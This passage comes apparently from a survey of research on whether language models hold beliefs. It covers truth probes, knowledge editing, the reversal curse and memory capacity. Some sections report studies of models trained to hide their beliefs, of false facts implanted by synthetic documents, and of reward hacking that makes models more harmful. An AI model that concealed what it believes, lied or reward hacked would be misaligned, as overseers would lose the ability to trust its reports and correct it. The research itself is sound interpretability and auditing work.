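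The second of these failures is hard to interpret because the score of 0.55 fits neither of two simple explanations. If the probes tracked literal truth, they should score near 0 on the expectation-inverted set, because its labels are reversed, and if they tracked honesty in the sense of doing what the user expects, they should score near 1. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones, as expected from its reversed labels. The instruction to pretend may change how the model represents the statements.

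The result for fiction bears directly on the attitude condition, because the model presumably does not believe that Frodo exists, yet the same directions separate true from false in both cases. A defender could reply that "Frodo carried the Ring" is short for "in the book, Frodo carried the Ring", which is true, and the model may well believe it. A better test would use a proposition that is true in the story and false outside it. For example, Greg could live in Italy in a novel when the model has learned that he actually lives in Peru.

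Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well in each domain as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on single domains may not find it. This is right if a general truth direction is any direction that separates true from false in all domains, but the model need not represent truth along that direction. Suppose the model represents truth along (1, 0) for facts and along (0, 1) for replies to a user, and the other coordinate stays constant in each case. The direction (1, 1) then separates true from false in both domains, although the model doesn't represent truth along it in either.

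Whether a probe transfers depends on how its direction compares with the best direction for the new domain, but the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare them. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but they rank the new statements identically if the statements' activation vectors differ only in the first entry. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how much the test data vary along each direction. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions with and without instructions, which could partly reflect this problem, although they also found that probes often transferred badly between the two conditions.

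Ying and colleagues separated general directions from specific ones by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating this on what remained. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each was accurate in every domain. After removing these and others that several domains shared, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. Truth itself may therefore not meet the single-direction condition.

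Chat training seems to have made Llama 70B represent sycophantic lies less like other lies. Probes for other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after it. This change might explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together.

The steering results are a further reason to doubt the general direction's role. Ying and colleagues tested Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Steering along specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general one lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the ratio itself by 5% and lowering it by 7%. The questions also favoured directions trained on facts, and the specific direction for sycophancy lowered the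 ratio even more than the general one did. Still, if the general direction were the model's own mark of belief, moving activations along it should have made correct answers more likely.

Detecting lies is harder still when a model has been trained to conceal what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held these beliefs. When models were prompted to lie, the probes had done better on more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on the models trained to have hidden beliefs. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

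### How a truth direction could arise

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it is not obvious why they should separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that falsehoods cluster. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly not having happened. If these were spread at random, 0.044% of event pairs from the same article would consist of two such events, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next words better by assigning a higher probability to another.

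The toy model is a one-layer transformer that reads sequences such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both answers are correct in most sequences and random in the rest. The network memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps, but a direction that separated true from false sequences emerged only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network stopped confidently predicting the correct second answer after a wrong first one.

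The direction comes from comparing the answer the network has stored with the answer in the text. When the network processes "France's capital", it retrieves "Paris" from memory, and when it processes the answer in the text, it subtracts that answer. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which turns a difference in length into a difference in direction. In a simplified example, every sequence contributes a fixed component of length 1. A true sequence adds nothing else, so the fixed component is still 1 after rescaling. A false sequence adds four perpendicular leftovers of length 1, which makes the total length √5, so rescaling shrinks the fixed component to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and a single projection can then separate true sequences from false ones.

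If real models work like this, a low value along the truth direction means that the text conflicts with what the model has memorised, which is close to disbelief. But the network uses this information to infer what kind of text it is processing, and after a false statement it predicts more falsehoods. Llama 3 8B behaves similarly, as two false sentences before a question made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely than two true ones did. Adding the difference of means to the activations raised the correct answer's probability even after false sentences. This direction came from the same kind of statement as the questions, so the result is consistent with the finding that specific directions steer better than general ones.

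The toy model also can't distinguish truth from frequency, because the "true" answer is just the one that usually follows the subject. A common misconception would count as true. This is an objection to calling the direction a truth direction, but not to reading it as belief, since a model that learned the misconception might well believe it.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements help us judge how belief-like such directions are. Accuracy requires that most of the statements marked as true are true, on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed. The idea is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Truth directions clearly meet this requirement on simple facts. But we can test accuracy only on settled questions, and an auditor is more likely to need answers to unsettled ones. On settled questions, many other properties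 also coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

Coherence requires that attitudes fit together logically and do not change when someone rephrases a statement. Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction handles "not", "and" and "or" fairly well. Herrmann and Levinstein also want degrees of belief to roughly follow the laws of probability, which AUROC does not test. A direction could have an AUROC of 1 and still score "Paris is in France and Proust was French" above "Paris is in France", although a conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts.

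Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that changes sign between subjects does not qualify, so the early-layer directions that reverse on negated statements fail. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a more complicated method, such as reading simple statements at earlier layers and complex ones at later layers, if one could predict which layer to read. The variation between layers that Poulis and colleagues found is therefore less damaging than the failures on sycophancy, because an auditor does not know in advance when a model is being sycophantic.

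The last requirement, use, is that the representation guides the model's output in the way a belief would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should recommend the newspaper. Most interventions so far have changed only a verdict or the answer to a factual question. A direction that merely prepared the model to output the word "true" could pass such tests without affecting any other decision. Use is also hard to test because the right effect depends on the model's aims. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but will use them to say different things.

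A separate test is needed to see whether the truth direction responds to goals. While an agent is trying to open a door, one could check whether activity along the direction is high for "the door is open" even though the door is still closed.

Truth directions are therefore fairly similar to beliefs for simple factual statements in a model's middle layers. The case for treating them as beliefs is much weaker when a model has a reason to output something it does not believe, which is when an auditor would most want to rely on them.

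### Inferring belief from behaviour

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes a behavioural approach that needs no directions. Each case is a yes-or-no question with an unknown answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or whether one condition in a social science experiment will have a higher average result than another. The model answers 16 prompts about each case, giving the probability of "yes" for some and making a decision that depends on it for others.

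The analysis assumes that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses. For a decision, the probability P that the model acts follows

logit(P) = α + β·logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β are constants for that prompt. With β = 4 and α = 2.77, the model acts half of the time when z is one third, 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and 6% of the time when z is 0.2. The formula forces a stronger belief to make the action more likely, so z cannot stand for an arbitrary pattern in the responses. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not improve the predictions detectably.

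Some prompts presented the same decision in three ways. One told the model to act if the probability was above one third, another said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that won two points or lost one. Someone who maximises expected value would use the same threshold each time. Weaker models used different thresholds, and often required a higher probability before they would bet. The strongest models came close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. An analysis fitted to other domains and other versions of the question still predicted their decisions.

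One estimate of belief predicts many different decisions, which is evidence of coherence and use that the experiments on truth directions mostly lack. The content is also clear, because the prompt states the proposition. But a model that deceived consistently across all 16 prompts would still produce a coherent z.

Beliefs inferred in this way also change while a model reasons. When two models wrote several lines of reasoning about the same case, which one a model had written accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities it then gave. A truth direction read before the reasoning starts could therefore measure a judgement that the model later abandons.

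Training a probe to predict z instead of the correct answer could combine the two approaches. On simple facts, the model's beliefs are nearly always true, so a probe cannot learn to distinguish belief from truth. In the kidney and Werewolf cases, the model is often uncertain and sometimes wrong. A direction that followed z when the model was wrong would be a much better candidate for belief than any direction found with true and false statements about cities. One could then test that direction on models trained to hide what they believe.

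## How facts are stored in a network's weights

Probes, SAEs and truth directions can reveal only beliefs that are active while a model processes a text. A model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is must also persist between texts, and such standing beliefs have to be stored in its weights. If each belief had its own separate part of the weights, an auditor could in principle list all of a model's beliefs without waiting for a text to activate them, and could delete one without changing the others.

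### Facts as terms in a sum

The simplest model of such storage is a linear associative memory. It represents each fact by a pair of vectors, a key k for what one asks about and a value v for the answer. Multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key gives a matrix, vkᵀ, and the memory is the sum of these matrices:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a tensor product, like those that can bind a person to a country in activations, but here it is part of the weights. To look up fact j, the network multiplies M by the fact's key. If the keys have length one, the result is

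Mkⱼ = vⱼ + the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ) over all other facts i.

Suppose Greg's key is (1, 0), Ana's is (0.6, 0.8), and Italy and Peru are again (1, 2) and (2, −1). If Greg lives in Italy and Ana in Peru, M has the rows (2.2, 1.6) and (1.4, −0.8). Multiplying M by Ana's key gives (2.6, 0.2), which is Peru plus 0.6 times Italy. The network can still answer correctly by comparing this result with each country, because its dot product is 5 with Peru and 3 with Italy.

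The two facts share the same weights. The entry 2.2, for example, is the sum of 1 from Greg's fact and 1.2 from Ana's. The facts are still separate terms in the sum, so anyone who knew Greg's key and value could subtract v₁k₁ᵀ and leave Ana's fact intact. But no one could work out from M alone which two facts were stored, because M is also the sum of a fact with key (1, 0) and value (2.2, 1.4) and another with key (0, 1) and value (1.6, −0.8).

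In activations, interference comes only from the features that are active on the current input. In M, every stored fact contributes to every lookup unless its key is perpendicular to the one in use, so interference depends on the total number of facts stored. With d perpendicular keys, a memory of d × d weights stores d facts without error. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a memory of this size with random keys and values can store nearly one fact per weight (about d² facts, apart from logarithmic factors) if the right answer only has to score higher than all the others.

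Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit on how many facts a large memory can store. With n facts and random vectors of dimension d, some matrix gets every answer right if d² is above 2n·log n, and none does if d² is below it. A rough calculation explains the formula. The right answer scores about 1, while the wrong answers' scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2n·log n)/d, and lookups begin to fail when this reaches 1. For d = 4,096, the limit is about 630,000 facts.

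This result assumes that every fact has a different answer. Nichani and colleagues note that a linear memory may hold as few as d facts when answers repeat, as they do when many people live in Italy. They also prove that an MLP with m hidden units can store about md facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

The MLPs in a transformer, also known as feed-forward layers, contain about two thirds of its weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has almost the same formula as a memory:

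output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector that enters the layer, and f is a simple function such as ReLU. The weights leading into hidden unit i form its key, and the weights leading out of it form its value. Each hidden unit acts as a memory cell that adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to how well the input matches its key.

The function f can prevent some of the interference in the linear memory. If each cell subtracts 0.6 before applying ReLU, Greg's cell has strength 0.4 for Greg's key and 0 for Ana's, so it contributes nothing when the network looks up Ana.

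Geva and colleagues found that keys correlate with patterns in the training text that people can recognise, and that values make certain next words more likely. The patterns are mostly shallow in lower layers and more related to meaning in upper ones. A cell resembles an SAE latent because each has one vector for reading and another for writing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this comparison explicit.

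A cell that matches "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Paris" would come close to storing one fact. But a layer typically has four times as many cells as the residual stream has dimensions, so a model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would have about 524,000 cells. If the model stores more facts than that, some cells must help store more than one. A cell's key may also match several patterns, and producing one answer may require several cells.

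### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a method for finding where a model retrieves a fact. They first run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and save its activations. Then they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". In a third run, they keep the noise but restore the saved activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers. If "Paris" becomes likely again, the restored activations carried information about the answer. In an example about the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

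According to the blog post *But is it really in Rome?*, 1,000 such traces showed larger effects in earlier layers than in later ones. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs retrieve the fact while the model processes the subject, and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a linear associative memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of language model, describes the steps. The key k* is the vector that W receives at the last token of the subject. An optimisation finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when W outputs it. Finally, ROME adds to W a matrix Δ, the product of one column vector and one row vector, so that (W + Δ)k* is approximately v*.

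The two-fact memory shows how such an edit can change other facts. Moving Greg to Peru requires changing the result for his key from (2.2, 1.4) to (2, −1), a difference of (−0.2, −2.4). If Δ is this difference multiplied by Greg's key, the result for Ana's key also shifts, by 0.6 times the difference. Replacing Greg's key in that multiplication with the row vector (1, −0.75) avoids this, because the vector's product is 1 with Greg's key and 0 with Ana's. ROME uses statistics about the keys of other subjects for a similar purpose. But once those other keys span the whole space, every edit affects at least one of them.

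An edit of this kind can be separated from the rest of the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the edited layer can be identified from the edit's simple form. A fact learned in ordinary training is harder to isolate, because training changes many weights at once and no one knows what to subtract to remove it.

### Effects on related statements

The edited model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded. But if it believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, it should also infer what follows from that. The RippleEdits benchmark, by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether edited models do this. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports the accuracy of three editing methods after 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, makes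 many edits at once, and AlphaEdit restricts its updates to protect other facts.

| Test | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Further fact about the new answer | Profession of Prince's sibling | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Indirect description of the subject | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
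| Another name for the subject | Sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other relations unchanged | Mother of Prince | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

*ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical implication the most challenging category, but in this comparison no method got any indirect description right. A key-value memory would explain the failure. The edit attaches a new value to the key that the model computes from the name "Prince". When the text mentions only the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model has to identify him, and it may do so without Prince's key reaching the edited layer.

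Edited models also have trouble with a much simpler task, labeling a statement of the edited fact as true or false. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes an edit that changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English. Edited models usually gave the new answer to a direct question, but every editing method did significantly worse on the true-or-false version. The edit may therefore link a prompt to a word without changing what the model represents as true.

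Other edits alter facts that seem unrelated to the edited one. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes such effects on facts whose representations lie close to that of the edited fact, as one would expect if their keys overlap.

These failures show that the edit changes less than a change of belief would, but they are weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact. The model may have learned the location of the Eiffel Tower from thousands of sentences and stored it under many keys. Several entries would then represent the same proposition, and an edit to one would leave the others in place.

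### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often took successful edits as evidence that they had found where the model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, had learned. They traced each fact, edited it at nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

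ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9. Causal tracing placed many facts outside those layers, yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase on average. The average was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

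A simple explanation is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh another layer's contribution, wherever the original fact is stored. A successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the answer came from there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion by intervening on activations. In their example, the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

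*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that causal tracing locates the area related to the entity, not the whole fact. Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" removes all the model's information about the tower, so restoring an activation may bring back the tower's height and designer along with its location.

Where facts are stored may also differ between networks. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store the same set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP, as long as the one used is large enough. Two models could therefore answer every question identically but store the facts in different places.

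### Facts learned in one direction

Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits, although the sentences express the same proposition.

Ordinary training can have a similar result, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. A language model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can name the film when given the director, but often can't name the director when given the film. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a reversed question is a fair test only if its answer follows from the original fact. For example, "Greg lives in Italy" does not make Greg the correct answer to "Who lives in Italy?"

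If the weights stored a proposition linking two names as one unit, the model should be able to retrieve it from either name. Models use facts much more flexibly when the prompt contains them, so the difficulty lies in storing or retrieving facts, not in understanding the sentence.

An associative memory shows how this can happen. M contains Greg's fact in a form that works in both directions. Multiplying M by Italy's vector from the left gives (5, 0), which is five times Greg's key. But a network multiplies its weights by the incoming vector from one side only, so it can only use the fact to get from Greg to Italy.

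The reversal curse depends on how the model is trained. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares ordinary next-word prediction with two masking methods, which hide words and train the model to restore them. The models saw many facts in both directions during training, but saw the test facts only in the forward direction. Models trained with next-word prediction scored close to 0% on the reversed questions. On facts about fictional celebrities, masking raised accuracy to 86.4% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0% with a version of masking adapted for next-word predictors. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test.

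Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether the successful models had combined the two directions into one representation. In the MLPs, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store two entries. The distance is limited evidence for this, because the answer to one question is the film and the answer to the other is the director, so the activations should differ even if the models store only one entry. The result of never hiding the name in training is more convincing, because these models learned to give the director's name only if training had required them to predict such names.

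Masked diffusion models, which produce text by filling in hidden words, are also less prone to the reversal curse, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for ordinary language models. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit of neural networks. But a model that answers correctly in both directions may still not store each proposition as a unit, since two one-way entries would produce the same answers.

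### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Researchers can also implant a false fact through ordinary training. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the fact is true, and the researchers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. The study measured whether the model used the fact in related tasks and maintained it when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for genuine knowledge. These tests cover much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

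One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the correct 350°F. The tests included related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and challenges to the false claim. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without its consequences. Prompted models did well on related tasks but often gave up the claim when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents usually did well on both kinds of test, and mostly kept the belief even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.

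The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether the model believes the law, because whether it treats the law as true depends on the task.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Detecting the falsehoods does not prove that the model represents them as false, because the probes may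 have picked up on the style of the synthetic documents.

Models that learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks (reward hacking) can become harmful in unrelated situations. Telling the model during this training that reward hacking is acceptable largely prevents this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection from a standing belief by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed this view, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate.

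When Jose and Stastny then trained this model to reward hack, it became more harmful than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores on their scale ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. When documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models adopted those views after learning to hack, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones. Similarly, adding a term to M does not remove the terms already there. The result may not apply to factual beliefs, such as those about baking temperatures, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement.

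Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, Qwen3 8B, to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact in the tag before it, and then tested it with new facts. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and to 0.86 after 10,000. The model abandoned the new facts more easily under pressure than models trained on documents about one particular fact abandoned theirs.

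The weights of this model contain a general disposition to treat the tag's contents as known. They can't contain the new facts, because the model never trained on them. A model can therefore act as if it had long believed something that isn't stored in its weights, and an auditor who searched only the weights would miss it.

In the same experiments, implanting one false fact by training models on documents about it also made the models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, even though the documents were not about those things. The model with the tag mostly kept this ability.

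### An argument against beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues used shared storage to argue against treating beliefs as separate causes. In their example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler says that he stayed at the hotel and returned on the train, and Clouseau infers that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both led to this inference.

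Their example of a system without separate causes, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Half of the input encodes an animal and the other half a property. They trained it on 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither proposition was in its training set.

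Network A stores all 16 propositions in the same 70 or so weights and biases, many of which take part in every answer. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur played a role in its output for a proposition about fish. They trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, and no identifiable part of them corresponded to the extra proposition. Their conclusion that there are no beliefs follows only if human memory works this way, and they do not claim that it does.

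Some critics reply that the separate states are in the activations. "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern across the four hidden units, and that pattern could be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last for years, while an activation pattern disappears with the input. They add that a person has many beliefs at once, but a network has only one pattern at a time. Superposition weakens the second objection but doesn't answer the first.

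Others identified a belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues object that they are not separate causes, because the same weights underlie all of them. We therefore cannot say that the disposition concerning the hotel played a causal role and the one concerning the train did not.

Larger networks make this objection less convincing. In a feed-forward layer, a memory cell can be active on one input and inactive on another, and researchers can switch it off to see whether the answer changes. If separate cells stored Clouseau's two beliefs, researchers could test which one he used. In a linear memory, stored facts can contribute to an answer by degrees, as when the fact about Greg adds 0.6 of Italy to the answer to a question about Ana. Everyday psychology is probably compatible with a belief contributing a little to an inference,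 but it would be strange if nearly everything Clouseau believed contributed a little to all his inferences.

Critics have also replied that the network might store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed, just as a computer can scatter a sentence across its memory and still delete it without disturbing anything else. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but see no reason to expect one. The matrix M is a small example of such storage, since its facts share weights and one can still remove them one at a time. ROME shows that one can add an association to a large model in this form. But its failures with indirect descriptions and reversed questions suggest that it adds something less than a belief.

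Some philosophers reject the premise about everyday psychology. Bogdan denies that it is committed to any particular architecture of the mind. Egan argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that our everyday talk of beliefs could be true even if neural networks fail to support it, just as tables and chairs exist even though quantum physics does not support our everyday notion of objects. On such views, a network could have beliefs even if the facts it stores are thoroughly mixed together in its weights.

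Experiments have yet to settle whether trained networks have a hidden separable code. Parameter decomposition tries to break the weights into parts directly, instead of starting from activations. It looks for simple matrices that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Requiring only a few per input is important because a matrix such as M can be broken down in many ways, and how the network uses it on different inputs could favour one of them. To support the everyday picture of belief, removing one part would have to make the model lose a single belief in all its uses, including reversed questions and indirect descriptions, and keep everything else, as happened to Henry during his nap.

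## How storage in networks differs from human memory

Ramsey and colleagues left open whether human memory works like their small network. Many people assume it does not, because networks compress everything they learn into the same weights while people store each memory separately. If they were right, human memory would come closer to a one-to-one match than networks do. To test this assumption, we can compare how much networks and human memory hold, what they discard, how they keep similar items apart and how they add new ones.

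### Bits per parameter

Researchers measure in bits how much a network has stored. Picking out one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits, so learning which of 200 countries Greg lives in takes about 7.6 bits. A model that gives the correct answer probability p lacks −log₂ p of those bits. If Greg lives in Italy and the model gives Italy a probability of one half, it lacks one bit and has stored the other 6.6. Researchers add up the stored bits over all facts and divide by the number of parameters to get the bits per parameter.

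Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this measure to invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, for a total of 47.6 bits per person, and wrote these facts into varied English sentences. They then trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Removing all the MLPs made almost no difference at 1,000 appearances, so attention weights can store facts too.

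Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage using meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A model that has memorised part of a sequence predicts it better, so one can encode the sequence in fewer bits with the model's help. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete sequences.

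One plausible reason for the difference is that Morris and colleagues counted every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers on bare triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each entity, and still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. They looked for the smallest network that reproduced every fact correctly, whereas Morris and colleagues measured the total a network stores when it is full, at which point it may have memorized many sequences only in part. The studies did not test how much this difference in method matters.

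The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on which parameters one counts. In the largest test by Basareh and colleagues, a one-layer network with 19 dimensions learned 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. These facts contain about 700,000 bits, and the network has about 321,000 parameters, or 2.2 bits per parameter. But 99% of the parameters are token embeddings, and the remaining 4,617 amount to fewer than one for every ten facts.

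Other tasks give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The limit for a linear associative memory, d² = 2n·log n, comes to 0.72 bits per weight.

| Estimate | Data | Bits per parameter | Implied for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) |
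| Basareh and colleagues | Bare triples | 2.04–2.19 | 16.3–17.5 billion bits (2.0–2.2 GB) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 appearances | 2 | 16 billion bits (2 GB) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 appearances | 1 | 8 billion bits (1 GB) |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 6.4 billion bits (0.8 GB) |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store the country of residence of 2 billion people, with 200 possible countries, if it had nothing else to learn. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these capacity tests had half a billion parameters.

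Bits per parameter do not show whether each fact has its own place in the weights. One result from Basareh and colleagues suggests that facts share storage when possible. They trained some networks on symmetric relations, such as "sibling of", including every fact in both directions. For datasets of 360 facts or more, these networks needed fewer dimensions than networks trained on the same number of unrelated facts, which would not have happened if they had stored each fact and its reverse independently.

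### Two estimates of human capacity

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimated the capacity of human memory from behaviour, using a method that Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read texts, looked at pictures or listened to music, and answered questions about them minutes or days later. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, which detect even vague memories. Landauer often compared the scores with those of a control group that had never seen the material. If the control group got 50% of true-or-false questions right and the first group got 75%, for example, each answer would reflect about 0.19 bits of memory. Dividing the total number of bits by the study time gave about two bits per second for every kind of material.

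At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day for 70 years would accumulate about 3 billion bits. Landauer also accounted for forgetting and estimated how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory. The estimates were all around one billion bits.

The other estimate starts from synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses in the rat hippocampus, a brain region needed to form new memories of facts and events. These synapses sit on small bulges called spines, which are generally larger when the synapse is stronger. In 17 cases, two synapses on the same branch connected the same two neurons, so both had the same history of activity. The spines in each pair were nearly equal in size, with a typical variation of 8%, while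 spines in general differed by a factor of up to 60. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, so the size of a synapse can store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

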